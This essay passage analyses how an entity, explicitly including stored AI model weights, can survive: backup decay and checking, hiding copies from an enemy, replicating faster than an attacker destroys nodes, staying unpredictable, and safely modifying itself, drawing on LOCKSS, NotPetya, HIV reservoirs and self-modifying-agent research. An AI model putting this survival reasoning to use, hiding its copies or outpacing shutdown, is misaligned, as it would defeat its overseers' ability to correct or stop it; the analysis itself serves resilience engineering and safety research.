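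Storage media decay, often sooner than their makers expect. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues, 2006) cites studies of CDs that often lasted only two to five years, although manufacturers expected them to last for decades, or even 75 to 100 years. If the copies are encrypted, losing the key makes them all useless at once.

An intact backup may also be impossible to find. Baker and colleagues describe a large company that closed a research laboratory, copied its projects to tape, and sent the tapes to another laboratory. By the time researchers there wanted some of the data, nobody could tell what was on which tape, and there was too much material to index again.

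Restoring an entity requires equipment that can read its backup. In 1986, the BBC published a survey of life in Britain on 12-inch laser discs to mark 900 years since the Domesday Book. By the early 2000s few working players remained, and researchers had to write software that imitated the original computer. Anyone who knows abbreviated Latin can read the Domesday Book itself. Stored AI model weights are more like the laser discs, because they can't run without suitable chips and software.

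Finally, somebody has to be there to restart the entity and keep it going. The attack of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, and its work passed successfully to a second centre across a river. But chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching the second centre, and Baker and colleagues report that it eventually could not continue unattended. (Whether the restored entity is the same one is a separate question.)

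Owners can find many of these problems by rehearsing a full restoration on spare machines. Checking that a backup file exists tests only one or two of the steps.

### How repair time affects survival

Engineers use a simple formula to estimate how long data on two copies will last. Let MTTF be the mean time to failure of one copy, and MTTR the mean time to repair it, counted from the moment of failure. While both copies work, one or the other fails at an average rate of 2/MTTF. The chance that the survivor also fails before the repair is finished is about MTTR/MTTF. Multiplying the two gives a rate of total loss of 2·MTTR/MTTF², so the mean time to data loss is

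MTTF² / (2·MTTR).

If each copy lasts five years on average, the results are as follows:

| Time from failure to repair | Mean time to data loss |
|---|---|
| 1 day | about 4,560 years |
| 1 week | about 650 years |
| 1 month | 150 years |
| 6 months | 25 years |

The formula is accurate only when a repair takes much less time than a copy usually lasts. A fuller calculation, which lets repair times vary at random, adds 1.5 times the MTTF to the result. This hardly changes the first row but raises the last to about 32 years. Without repairs, the data last 7.5 years on average, only 1.5 times as long as a single copy.

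Doubling the mean time to failure makes the data last four times as long, but better disks can be expensive. Baker and colleagues compared two disks on sale in 2005. The better one had a 3 per cent chance of failing visibly in five years, against 7 per cent for the other, and cost about 14 times as much for the same capacity. Repairing failures in a day instead of a week would make the data last longer than buying the better disks would. For archives that don't need fast disks, Baker and colleagues preferred to buy more of the cheap ones and keep them independent of each other.

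### Faults that nobody notices

Repair can't begin until someone detects the fault. People notice when a disk stops spinning, but a disk with one unreadable patch seems normal until someone tries to read that patch, which in an archive may not happen for decades. A mistakenly deleted file, a missing decryption key, or a document that a censor altered can go unnoticed for just as long.

Baker and colleagues added hidden faults to the formula. In their main example, two disks each suffer a visible fault about once in 160 years, and hidden faults are five times as common. With no checks, the estimated mean time to data loss is 32 years, which implies a 79 per cent chance of loss within 50 years. Reading through the disks three times a year raises the mean to 6,129 years and cuts the 50-year risk to 0.8 per cent.

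The paper's formula omits the factor of 2 derived above, which would halve its estimate of 6,129 years. Even then, regular checks would make the data last about a hundred times longer than it would without them. If faults share causes, so that one fault makes the next ten times more likely, the 6,129-year estimate falls to 613 years.

In the model, each check finds every fault and does no harm. In practice, checking wears out equipment and gives an attacker another way in. Faulty repair software can also turn an obvious failure into a hidden one that everybody believes is fixed.

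### Libraries that check each other's copies

The LOCKSS system ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") shows how an archive can check itself for decades. Its founders recall in Rosenthal (2025), *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture*, that they designed it to work like a paper library. Each library keeps its own copies of journals on its own cheap computer, and no central organisation controls them all.

*Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) describes how the computers compare copies. About every three months, each one invites a random sample of the others to vote on a part of its collection, usually one year of a journal. Each voter calculates a short code, called a hash, from its own copy. Identical copies give the same hash, and even a small difference changes it. According to *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital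 Preservation System*, voters must also include a fresh random number in the calculation, which stops a computer from reusing an old answer after its copy has decayed.

The computer does nothing until the next poll if nearly all the votes match its copy. If nearly all of them differ, it fetches a replacement from one of the voters that disagreed and counts the votes again. Any result in between raises an alarm, and a person investigates.

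A majority vote needs at least three copies, and LOCKSS's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends at least four because one may be unavailable at any time.

LOCKSS deliberately repairs damage slowly. Its *Preservation Principles* warns that a system that makes repairs quickly and automatically can spread a corrupted version just as fast. The delay does little harm when faults are rare, although it seems to conflict with the repair-time formula. In more than 200 machine-years of testing, Maniatis and colleagues saw only one computer with undetected errors that affected the votes. At that rate, with a check every three months, about one copy in 1,600 would be damaged at any moment.

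Maniatis and colleagues also simulated an attacker who secretly controlled some of 1,000 computers and wanted to replace a document without raising an alarm. The attacker had unlimited computing power and could behave honestly for up to 20 years before attacking. They counted the damage as irrecoverable once more than half of all copies were bad. Attackers who started with 34 per cent of the computers or fewer never caused irrecoverable damage. Those who started with between 35 and 40 per cent succeeded in at most 12 per cent of runs.

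These results depend on where the computers find their voters. In the safest setup, each computer regularly renewed a tenth of its contact list from libraries it had a relationship with outside the system. When it renewed only 4 per cent, an attacker who initially controlled about a quarter of the computers could sometimes win. The simulations also assume that the libraries run several independently written versions of the software, but Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that such versions could still share mistakes.

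CLOCKSS, a related archive at about a dozen libraries around the world, has restored lost publications. The chemistry journal *Heterocycles* stopped publishing in 2023 after 50 years, and its back issues vanished from the publisher's website, even for subscribers. In June 2024, Stanford and the University of Edinburgh used their archived copies to put all 106 volumes online for everyone. CLOCKSS's *Preserving Scholarship for Future Generations* explains that readers can't use the archived material until an event like this, but the libraries' computers keep checking it in the meantime.

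### The conflict between hiding and checking

An owner has to visit a hidden backup to learn whether it has decayed, but each visit could lead an enemy to it. The check itself can also do harm. Baker and colleagues note that reading a tape can damage it, and so can the handling when staff fetch it from a secure store, load it into a reader and take it back.

A simple model shows how often to check. Two copies each have a mean time to failure of MTTF, and all their faults are hidden. The owner checks both n times a year and repairs any fault at once. A fault then goes unnoticed for half the interval between checks on average, or 1/(2n) years. Using this as the repair time gives a yearly risk of losing both copies of 1/(n·MTTF²). Each check also has a probability s of revealing the hiding place, and an enemy who finds it destroys both copies. This adds a yearly risk of about ns, so the total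 is

1/(n·MTTF²) + ns.

The first term falls as checks become more frequent, while the second rises. The total is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

n = 1/(MTTF·√s).

If the MTTF is five years and s is 0.0001, the best number is 20 checks a year:

| Checks a year | Yearly risk from hidden faults | Yearly risk from discovery | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.01% | 25 years |
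| 4 | 1% | 0.04% | 96 years |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 250 years |
| 52 | 0.08% | 0.52% | 168 years |
| 365 | 0.01% | 3.65% | 27 years |

If the owner checks at the best rate, the data lasts MTTF/(2√s) on average. Making each check a hundred times less likely to reveal the hiding place makes the data last only ten times longer, and the owner must also check ten times as often. Durable materials are especially useful for a secret store because a medium that lasts twice as long doubles the data's average lifetime and lets the owner check half as often.

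The owner can do much better by keeping the two copies in separate secret places, where finding one gives no clue to the other. A single discovery is then not fatal, because if an enemy destroys one copy, the owner can use the other to replace it at a new location. With daily checks, the average lifetime rises from 27 years to about 6,500, even though each check is as likely as before to reveal the place it visits. The LOCKSS founders similarly advise making some copies easy to find but making it hard to find them all.

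Knowledge of a backup's location can also be lost. If only one person knows it, that person's death can end the entity. Telling more people reduces this risk but makes a leak more likely. Maniatis and colleagues designed LOCKSS to avoid long-term secrets such as encryption keys, because they are hard to back up and tend to leak over time.

### The dormant copies of HIV

HIV survives treatment through hidden backups. The virus inserts its genes into the DNA of the immune cells it infects, and in some of these cells the genes stay switched off. These cells make no viral proteins, so the immune system can't tell them from healthy ones. Antiretroviral drugs stop the virus from spreading to new cells but don't remove these dormant copies. If a patient stops treatment, the virus usually returns within weeks.

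The cells that carry copies of HIV don't last long. *Extensive proteomic and transcriptomic changes quench the TCR/CD3 activation signal* gives half-lives of 20 to about 100 days for the main type. With a half-life of 50 days, a million infected cells would all be gone in under three years. But in patients, the number of infected cells halves only about every 44 months during the first seven years of treatment. Even at that rate, according to *Are T cells the only HIV-1 reservoir?*, clearing them could take 73 years.

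McMyn, Varriale and colleagues (2023), in *The latent reservoir of inducible, infectious HIV-1 does not decrease*, found that the decline then stops. They took blood from 42 people whose treatment had suppressed the virus for 22 years on average, and counted the resting cells that could still produce infectious virus. A half-life of 44 months would have left about 0.02 such cells per million. They found 0.62, slightly more than the 0.54 measured in people treated for less than seven years. Their model suggests that after seven years the number doubles about every 23 years, though the data also fit no change. A DNA test, which also counts intact viruses that the first method fails to activate, showed a continuing decline with a half-life of about nine years.

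Infected cells maintain the number by dividing, which copies the viral genes along with the cells' own. About 80 per cent of the viruses that McMyn and colleagues grew had an outer-coat gene identical to that of another virus from the same sample, as expected if infected cells were dividing. Copying by division largely avoids the conflict between hiding and checking, because a cell can copy the viral genes without switching them on. But nothing checks the copies for errors, and fewer than one in ten of those in the patients' cells were intact.

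Some researchers are trying to cure HIV by destroying its backups. Their drugs switch on the dormant viral genes, in the hope that the immune system or the virus itself will then kill the cells that carry them.

### Seeds and frozen worms

A seed contains a plant's genetic information and enough food to start growing, and warmth and water can restart it without anyone's help. *A novel nematode species from the Siberian permafrost shares adaptive mechanisms* (Shatilovich, Gade and colleagues, 2023) cites a lotus seed that germinated after 1,000 to 1,500 years in an ancient lake bed.

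Testing whether a seed can still grow uses up the seed. In 1879, the botanist William Beal buried 20 bottles of seeds in Michigan so that his successors could dig one up every five years. They later lengthened the interval to ten years and then twenty to make the bottles last. Some seeds from the bottle they opened in 2021 still grew. Only a few people know where the remaining bottles are.

Seed banks grow new seed when too few of their old seeds germinate, and they keep duplicates elsewhere. The agricultural research centre ICARDA had sent copies of its collection near Aleppo in Syria to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic. After war cut it off from the originals, it withdrew about 38,000 samples from the vault in 2015. Its staff grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, then sent fresh seed back to Svalbard. The restoration needed land, water and people who knew how to grow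 each crop.

Some animals can also stop and restart. Shatilovich and colleagues studied tiny worms called nematodes that revived after researchers thawed soil from a fossil rodent burrow 40 metres down in the Siberian permafrost. Radiocarbon dating of plant material from the burrow gave an age of about 46,000 years. The worms' age is an inference from this that depends on the soil having stayed frozen since. The species reproduces without males, so a single survivor could restore a population. The revived worms have produced more than 100 generations in the laboratory.

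Revivals are rare and provide little evidence of any one worm's chances. Researchers found living nematodes in only two of more than 300 permafrost samples. Survival also depends heavily on storage conditions. In experiments with another nematode, *C. elegans*, most dried larvae died within about ten days at room temperature, but larvae that were dried and then frozen at −80°C showed no significant drop in survival after 480 days.

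Both species survived best when the researchers first kept them in slightly dry air, which they did for four days with *C. elegans*. This gave the worms time to turn stored fat into trehalose, a sugar that helps protect their cells. A small proportion of the Siberian worms survived without this preparation. Dormancy therefore protects better against a slow drought than against a sudden disaster.

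### Maersk's surviving server

In June 2017, the malware NotPetya spread through the computers of Maersk, the Danish shipping company. It demanded a ransom but was designed to destroy data. WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) is the main account of what followed. According to an extract in *Sobering Account of the NotPetya Cyberattack* (2018), staff found backups of almost all the individual servers, between three and seven days old. But they could not find a backup of the domain controllers, the servers that map the network and control who can use what, and the other backups were of little use without one.

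Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, which constantly copied changes from each other so that any one could replace the rest (Bekker, 2018). This protected the company against losing one or even a hundred of them, but NotPetya simultaneously wiped every controller it could reach. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack.

The connection between Ghana and the recovery team in England was so slow that sending several hundred gigabytes of data would have taken days, and nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) describes how an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the drive to a colleague at the airport, who carried it to London.

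Maersk's chair later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days. BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* puts the cost at $250 million to $300 million. It also cautions that the Ghana story comes from journalism, not an official investigation. On the podcast *The Ransomware Files*, two former Maersk managers have separately described rescuing the only surviving copy of this data.

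Having many controllers helped only by making it more likely that one would happen to be offline during the attack. If each of 150 controllers is offline 0.5 per cent of the time, or about 44 hours a year, the chance that at least one is offline when an attack strikes is 53 per cent. A single backup that staff connected for only one hour a week would escape a sudden attack more than 99 per cent of the time. It could be up to a week out of date, but so were the server backups that Maersk used.

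### The fire in Daejeon

On 26 September 2025, a battery caught fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. The fire destroyed 96 computer systems and disrupted 647, according to Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire*. Lee (2025) reports in *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* that the postal and emergency call services were among those affected.

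One of the destroyed systems was G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of officials' work files and had no backup. Reports of how many people lost files range from 125,000 to 750,000. On 2 October, the government said that the data would be difficult to recover (Asia Business Daily, *We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*).

The size of G-Drive did not make a backup impossible, although it was the reported reason for not having one. Its 858 terabytes would fit on 43 disks of 20 terabytes each, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy them in about eight days. Later backups would have needed to copy only the changes. A proper backup service costs more than the disks alone.

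Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* reports that the other 95 destroyed systems had backups. But none of the 96 had standby servers ready to take over, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, so officials could have a system's data but nothing to run it on. After two weeks, only 157 of the 647 services had been restored, according to the security site Breached.company's *A Single Battery Fire Brought Down an Entire Government* (2025).

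Maersk could recover its network because a power cut had accidentally isolated one controller. The South Korean government's files were less likely to survive by a similar accident, because it had told officials to save their work on G-Drive and not on their office computers. This gave the government better control over its documents but removed many of the scattered copies that could have survived the fire.

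## Adapting to an adversary, and the risk of changing oneself

NotPetya missed one of Maersk's domain controllers because a power cut happened to have taken it offline. Anyone planning a second attack could read about this and target the disconnected copies first. A defence that never changes therefore gets weaker against an opponent that learns. An entity can respond by changing too, but a bad change could destroy it.

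### How a learning opponent raises the hazard

Suppose a safe has 10,000 possible combinations and a thief can try ten each night. If the owner never changes the combination and the thief never repeats a guess, the chance that the thief opens the safe on a given night, if all earlier guesses have failed, rises from 0.1 per cent on the first night to 0.2 per cent on the 501st and 100 per cent on the thousandth.

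If the owner picks a new combination at random every day, earlier failures no longer help the thief, and the chance stays at 0.1 per cent a night. The safe then lasts 1,000 nights on average instead of about 500. Changing the combination stops the hazard from rising, but the owner needs a better lock to lower it. A fifth digit would make the safe last 10,000 nights on average. If the thief then built a machine that could try a hundred combinations a night, the average would fall back to 1,000.

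### The race between copying and destruction

A birth-death model shows how an entity fares when it replaces its nodes while an attacker destroys them. Suppose that each node copies itself at an average rate of b a month, and that the attacker destroys each one at an average rate of d a month, independently of the others. Let q be the chance that a single node and all its descendants eventually disappear. The node's first event is destruction with probability d/(b + d) and copying with probability b/(b + d). After copying there are two nodes, and both lines die out with probability q². So

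q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q².

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. If b is greater than d, the chance of extinction is d/b, and an entity that starts with N nodes dies out with probability (d/b)^N. If b is less than or equal to d, extinction is certain.

| Nodes at the start | b is 1% above d | b is 10% above d | b is twice d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 39% | 0.1% |
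| 100 | 37% | 0.007% | about 1 in 10^30 |

These figures assume the entity can grow without limit. If its resources support only K nodes, a long enough run of bad luck will destroy it even when b is greater than d. If the entity starts with K nodes, and nodes stop copying whenever there are K of them, the average time to extinction in months is 1/(b − d) multiplied by the sum of [(b/d)^n − 1]/n for every n from 1 to K.

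| Copying and destruction rates, per month | Ceiling of 100 nodes | Ceiling of 200 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1.1, d = 1 | 1,400 years | 9 million years |
| b = 1.1, d = 1.2 | 27 months | 34 months |
| b = 1.32, d = 1.2 | 1,200 years | 8 million years |

If the attacker destroys nodes 20 per cent faster, the average lifetime of the smaller entity falls from 1,400 years to 27 months. Adding nodes then helps little, since even an entity with a million would last only about ten years. But if the entity also copies itself 20 per cent faster, it regains most of the lost time.

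Each side can also lower the other's rate. An attacker can lower b by cutting off spare parts or blocking the connections that carry new copies. The entity can lower d by hiding its nodes or fixing the weakness the attacker exploits. The model assumes that the attacker can't destroy all the nodes at once.

### The Red Queen

In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen examined how long groups of related species lasted in the fossil record. He found that within each broad kind of organism, a group's chance of dying out stayed about the same however long it had existed. He suggested that species can't gain a lasting advantage because their competitors, predators and prey keep evolving too. He named this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place. In the model above,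 b and d both rise while their ratio stays the same.

The fossil pattern alone is weak evidence for this explanation, because random accidents would also produce a constant chance of extinction. Later analyses of marine fossils found that older genera were less likely to die out than younger ones.

Biologists have also used the Red Queen hypothesis to explain why so many species reproduce sexually, and experiments can test that version more directly. In 2011, Levi Morran and colleagues reported an experiment with the nematode *C. elegans* and *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium that kills it. These worms can fertilise themselves, which produces offspring much like the parent, or mate with males, which mixes the genes of two worms. The researchers exposed some populations to dead bacteria and others to live bacteria from an unchanging stock. They exposed a third group to bacteria repeatedly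 collected from worms that had just died, so the bacteria could evolve along with their hosts.

The researchers had altered some worms so that they could only fertilise themselves. All of these populations died out within 20 generations when exposed to the evolving bacteria, but they survived the unchanging bacteria. Populations that always mated survived both. In populations that could either mate or fertilise themselves, the share of offspring from mating rose from roughly 20 per cent to more than 70 per cent with the evolving bacteria and stayed high. With the unchanging bacteria, it rose and then fell back.

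This is good evidence that an adapting opponent can destroy a population that would survive a fixed one. However, the researchers helped the bacteria by selecting the deadliest ones in each round, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how often such extinctions happen in nature.

### Evolutionary rescue

A population whose members die faster than they reproduce may still survive if a better-adapted variant appears in time. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue. While a population of N declines, it produces about N × b/(d − b) further offspring. Suppose that a proportion u of them are variants with rates b′ and d′, where b′ is greater than d′. Each variant's line then has a 1 − d′/b′ chance of lasting, so the chance of rescue is about

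1 − exp[−N × b/(d − b) × u × (1 − d′/b′)].

Suppose the birth rate b is 1.1, the death rate d is 1.2, and one offspring in 10,000 is a variant whose line has a one in eleven chance of lasting. A population of 1,000 then has about a 10 per cent chance of rescue, one of 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance, and one of 100,000 is almost sure to survive. If a worse danger raises d to 2.2, the population of 10,000 shrinks much faster, and its chance of rescue falls to about 9 per cent.

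Experiments fit both parts of this pattern. Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez (2009) exposed yeast to salt at a concentration that normally kills it. Large populations often shrank and then recovered as tolerant cells took over, while small ones usually died out. Haley Lindsey and colleagues (2013) exposed hundreds of bacterial populations (*E. coli*) to an antibiotic, raising its concentration at different speeds. They rebuilt the resistant strains one mutation at a time and found that some combinations of mutations could evolve only if the concentration rose slowly. A fast rise killed the intermediate forms before they could gain the next mutation.

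Evolutionary rescue preserves the lineage, but most of its members die. It also requires variants, which exact digital copying does not produce unless someone or something deliberately makes the copies different.

### When variation helps and when it harms

Variation protects a population from dangers that kill everything of one type. Schinazi (2014), in *Survival under high mutation rates*, models a population in which each child starts a new type with probability r. Each type has its own birth rate, and after some time a disaster kills all its members at once. The population can last forever only if each type founds, on average, more than one new type before it disappears.

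For example, suppose every type has a birth rate of 2 and an ordinary death rate of 1, and each type's disaster comes three units of time after the type first appears.

| Chance that a child starts a new type | New types founded by each type, on average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | Certain extinction |
| 5% | 1.5 | Survival possible |
| 30% | 3.5 | Survival possible |
| 100% | 1.9 | Survival possible |

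At a mutation rate of 1 per cent, a type has about 19 members on average when its disaster strikes, but it has usually founded no new types, so its line dies out. Schinazi adds that drugs meant to defeat HIV by making it mutate faster could therefore be useless or even counterproductive.

Schinazi proves that without these disasters, a population that can survive at some mutation rate above zero can also survive at every sufficiently low rate, so it doesn't need a high one. Too much mutation can be harmful, because a successful type keeps losing children to other types. With a birth rate of 2 and a death rate of 1, a type can't sustain itself if more than half of its children mutate. Variation therefore benefits a population when its type is likely to become a target, and otherwise the population does better by copying successful types.

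Differences between individuals can also help a population survive when their risks vary independently. *Does genetic diversity help survival?* (Fontes, Machado and Schinazi, 2023) models a population that gains one newcomer at each step, each with its own fixed chance of dying per step. If everyone's chance is 0.5 per cent, the population levels off at about 200. If the chances are spread evenly between zero and 1 per cent, the average newcomer's risk is the same, but members with the lowest risks accumulate, and the expected population reaches about 290 after 1,000 steps and 980 after a million.

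This unlimited growth depends on some newcomers being almost impossible to kill. If the newcomers' risks were spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 per cent, the population would level off at about 275. The model shows that diversity can make a population larger, but it doesn't measure the population's chance of survival, because the steady supply of newcomers prevents it from ever dying out.

### Many varied copies or one intelligent system

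Eubanks distinguishes two strategies for long survival. A lineage can make many varied copies and let the environment remove the unsuitable ones, as happens in evolution. A single intelligent system, such as a robot or a closely integrated civilisation, can instead learn to predict and avoid dangers.

He compares the strategies in the same survival game used to show how diversity can save a population. On each turn, the subject can play, sit out safely, or choose 0, which destroys it. Playing prolongs its life on a good turn, kills it on a bad one, and has no effect on a neutral one. The subject must choose without knowing which kind of turn is coming, and it wins if its lifespan grows without limit.

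In this game, a fire always plays, so it lasts only until the first deadly turn. A more careful subject can survive an environment it doesn't fully understand. If all even-numbered and prime-numbered turns are safe and the rest are deadly, a subject that plays only on even turns can live forever without knowing about primes.

A population can discover such a rule by losing the members that guess wrong, but a single system has to get every prediction right. A pattern that has held for a thousand turns may fail on the next. Eubanks compares such a failure to an eclipse, which nobody could predict just from knowing that day and night alternate. The system must therefore keep looking for broader rules. He concludes that having many varied copies is the more robust strategy.

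Caution is less risky in the game than in life, because sitting out a turn has no penalty, while a real organism may starve as it waits. The two strategies are also separate in the game, although a population of intelligent systems could use both.

The environment's moves may depend on what the subject has done before, so the game can also represent an adversary. Against an adversary, it helps the subject to be hard to predict as well as good at predicting. Suppose an attacker can make only one turn in ten deadly. If the subject plays on every tenth turn and the attacker has worked this out, the subject dies the next time it plays. If it chooses its turns at random, it has a 10 per cent chance of dying each time it plays, and a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten plays.

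### The halting argument

An intelligent system also has to predict itself. Over a long life it must replace worn parts and change outdated rules, so it may be able to change anything about itself, including the rule that it must never play 0, which Eubanks calls Rule Zero. He argues that no deterministic method can tell in general whether a self-modifying robot will eventually destroy itself, because this is a form of Alan Turing's halting problem.

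Turing showed that no test can determine, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. If such a test existed, a programmer could write a program that applied the test to itself and then did the opposite of what the test predicted, so the test would be wrong about that program. The same reasoning shows that no test can determine, for every program, whether the program will ever delete Rule Zero.

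This rules out a test that works for every possible robot, but not a proof about a particular one. Suppose that only one part of a robot's program can install changes, and that this part rejects any change to itself or to Rule Zero. An engineer could prove that the rule will stay in place without predicting anything else the robot will do, just as we can know that repeatedly adding 2 to 4 never gives an odd number without doing every addition. Eubanks accepts that particular programs may be predictable and recommends research into proving it. His argument therefore leaves open the possibility that some self-modifying systems can be sure of their own safety.

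Such a proof covers the program as written, so a hardware fault could still delete the rule. The robot could also keep the rule and still die by mistaking a deadly turn for a safe one.

Eubanks represents the risk of self-destruction with Ω, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined as the probability that a program will eventually stop if its binary digits are chosen by coin tosses. Eubanks multiplies an intelligent system's chance of survival by 1 − Ω, which he calls a "complexity tax", and says that nobody can usefully estimate Ω.

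No single number can describe the risk to every self-modifying system. This calculation treats a designed agent as a random program, but engineers choose a robot's code deliberately and can reject designs they can't analyse. The value of Ω also depends on the programming language. If a new language required every program to start with ten zeros, and ran for ever otherwise, Ω would be 1,024 times smaller, but the same robot would be no safer. Stopping also isn't the same as dying, since a program may stop because it has finished its job. Ω can still be estimated in some cases, and in 2002 Cristian Calude and colleagues calculated its first 64 binary digits for one language.

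### Proof before every change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that changes its own program only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The machine starts with a program for acting in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms, or starting assumptions, describe its hardware, its own code, the known properties of its environment, and its utility function, which measures success. The machine installs a replacement program when the search finds a proof that installing it now would give higher expected utility than keeping the present one. The replacement may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher.

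The machine could also keep its present program and continue searching for better changes, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. It also has to account for any later changes the new program might make. Schmidhuber argues that this prevents later changes from being destructive. The machine can't adopt a utility function just because it would make rewards easy to get, because it judges that change by its present utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) supports a similar idea by defining agents whose best policies all involve essentially no self-modification. It also warns that designers who ignore self-modification are likely to give agents faulty ways of valuing outcomes.

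Schmidhuber deals with the halting problem by having the machine ignore any change that it can't prove useful. It may therefore miss good changes, but he argues that people couldn't do much with an unprovable improvement either. The guarantee holds only if the axioms are correct, so a proof based on a wrong description of the hardware could approve a fatal change. The machine also maximises utility, which includes survival only if its designers made survival valuable.

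### The Löbian difficulty

A system that relies only on proofs has trouble approving a successor that does the same. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent, much like a Gödel machine, that departs from a safe default action only when it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. When considering whether to replace itself with a version that works the same way, the agent can't list everything the new version will do, but it can reason that the new version will depart from its default only with a proof. To approve the replacement, it must therefore assume that whatever the new version proves is true.

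If both versions use the same formal system, this assumption leads to a contradiction. It implies that if the system could prove 0 = 1, then 0 would equal 1. Since 0 does not equal 1, the system would be proving its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this strength can't do. A related theorem by Martin Löb shows that such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only when it can already prove the statement. An agent that trusted all its own proofs in this way could therefore prove anything, including that a terrible change was safe.

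Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed later. Waiting therefore seems safe at every step, so the agent never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent using the standard axioms of set theory avoids this mistake because it can't trust itself enough, but this also prevents it from approving even some obviously safe rewrites of itself.

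One solution gives each version a formal system slightly weaker than its predecessor's, so that the predecessor can prove it sound. An agent that starts seven levels up can then rewrite itself seven times. A better solution uses an endless series of systems, each of which proves the next sound for a limited class of statements. The class consists of statements that something holds at every moment, where a computer could check any given moment. It includes "The entity still exists at time t, for every t" if the environment is computable, but not "Someone will eventually press the button." The difficulty is therefore less serious for an agent that only needs to pass on a guarantee of survival than for one that needs to trust its successor about everything.

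Other work explores different ways around the problem. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's original paper on the obstacle, describes "tiling" agents that approve building agents very similar to themselves. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about their own reasoning, and proposes two replacements.

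It is unclear how much this matters for real systems, which seldom require a formal proof before changing. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but expect AI systems to use it when they need great confidence in new code. They also note that a method based on probabilities instead of proofs ran into almost the same procrastination paradox.

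### Testing changes instead of proving them

Most real systems test a change before accepting it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can accept every true improvement and reject every other change for all programs. For any gate, there is a candidate that runs the gate on itself, behaves badly if the gate accepts it and behaves well if the gate rejects it. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the gate's code secret makes such a candidate harder to build but doesn't remove the flaw.

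A gate can still reject every bad change if it is allowed to reject some good ones too. The simplest such gate rejects everything. A gate that requires proofs is more useful, but Moser and colleagues show that it will still miss infinitely many true improvements.

They also show that a gate can be reliable if it measures success only within a fixed time and considers a limited number of candidates. But such a gate can approve a series of changes that each make the system worse. Suppose a program can solve 100 tasks, but takes longer than the time limit on every one. Each update makes one task fast enough to pass and breaks another. After 50 updates, the score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks the program can solve without a time limit has fallen from 100 to 50. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the damage.

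Rejecting every uncertain change is dangerous too if an opponent is learning. Suppose that the hazard from an attacker starts at zero after each update and then rises steadily, reaching a rate of 10 per cent a year after one year. An entity that never updates itself survives for about four years on average. If it makes n updates a year, and each has a probability s of destroying it, its yearly hazard is about

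0.1/(2n) + ns.

| Chance that an update is fatal | Best number of updates a year | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 22 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 22 | 224 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 224 | 2,240 years |

Even quite dangerous updates are better than none against this attacker. As with checks on a hidden backup, the average lifetime grows only ten times longer when each update is made a hundred times safer.

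An entity with copies can reduce the danger of a faulty change by releasing it in stages, as CrowdStrike does, but this doesn't help if the fault stays hidden until every copy has the change. Some systems, such as Bitcoin, never force a change on every copy and let each operator decide whether to install new software.

### Asking earlier minds to judge

An entity may also change in ways that can't be seen in any single update. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) considers institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Such an institution could use error-correcting codes to store its goals exactly for millions of years. But its working systems would have to learn, and learning might change their goals even if the stored copy stayed the same.

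Forethought proposes storing complete minds from an early date. For a difficult decision, the institution would start a fresh copy of an early mind, tell it the facts it needs, and ask for its judgement. Several copies could hear the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. The institution could also frequently return ordinary systems to a tested state, and have less experienced versions supervise those that had learned more.

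An earlier mind can judge a new situation only after learning about it, and the new facts could change its goals too. If copies that heard the facts in different orders disagree, the institution can treat the disagreement as a warning. But copies with the same flaw could all make the same mistake, like the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A reset may also bring back a weakness that an attacker already knows how to exploit. Early minds are therefore better suited to judging whether a change fits the original goals than to deciding how to defend against a new threat.

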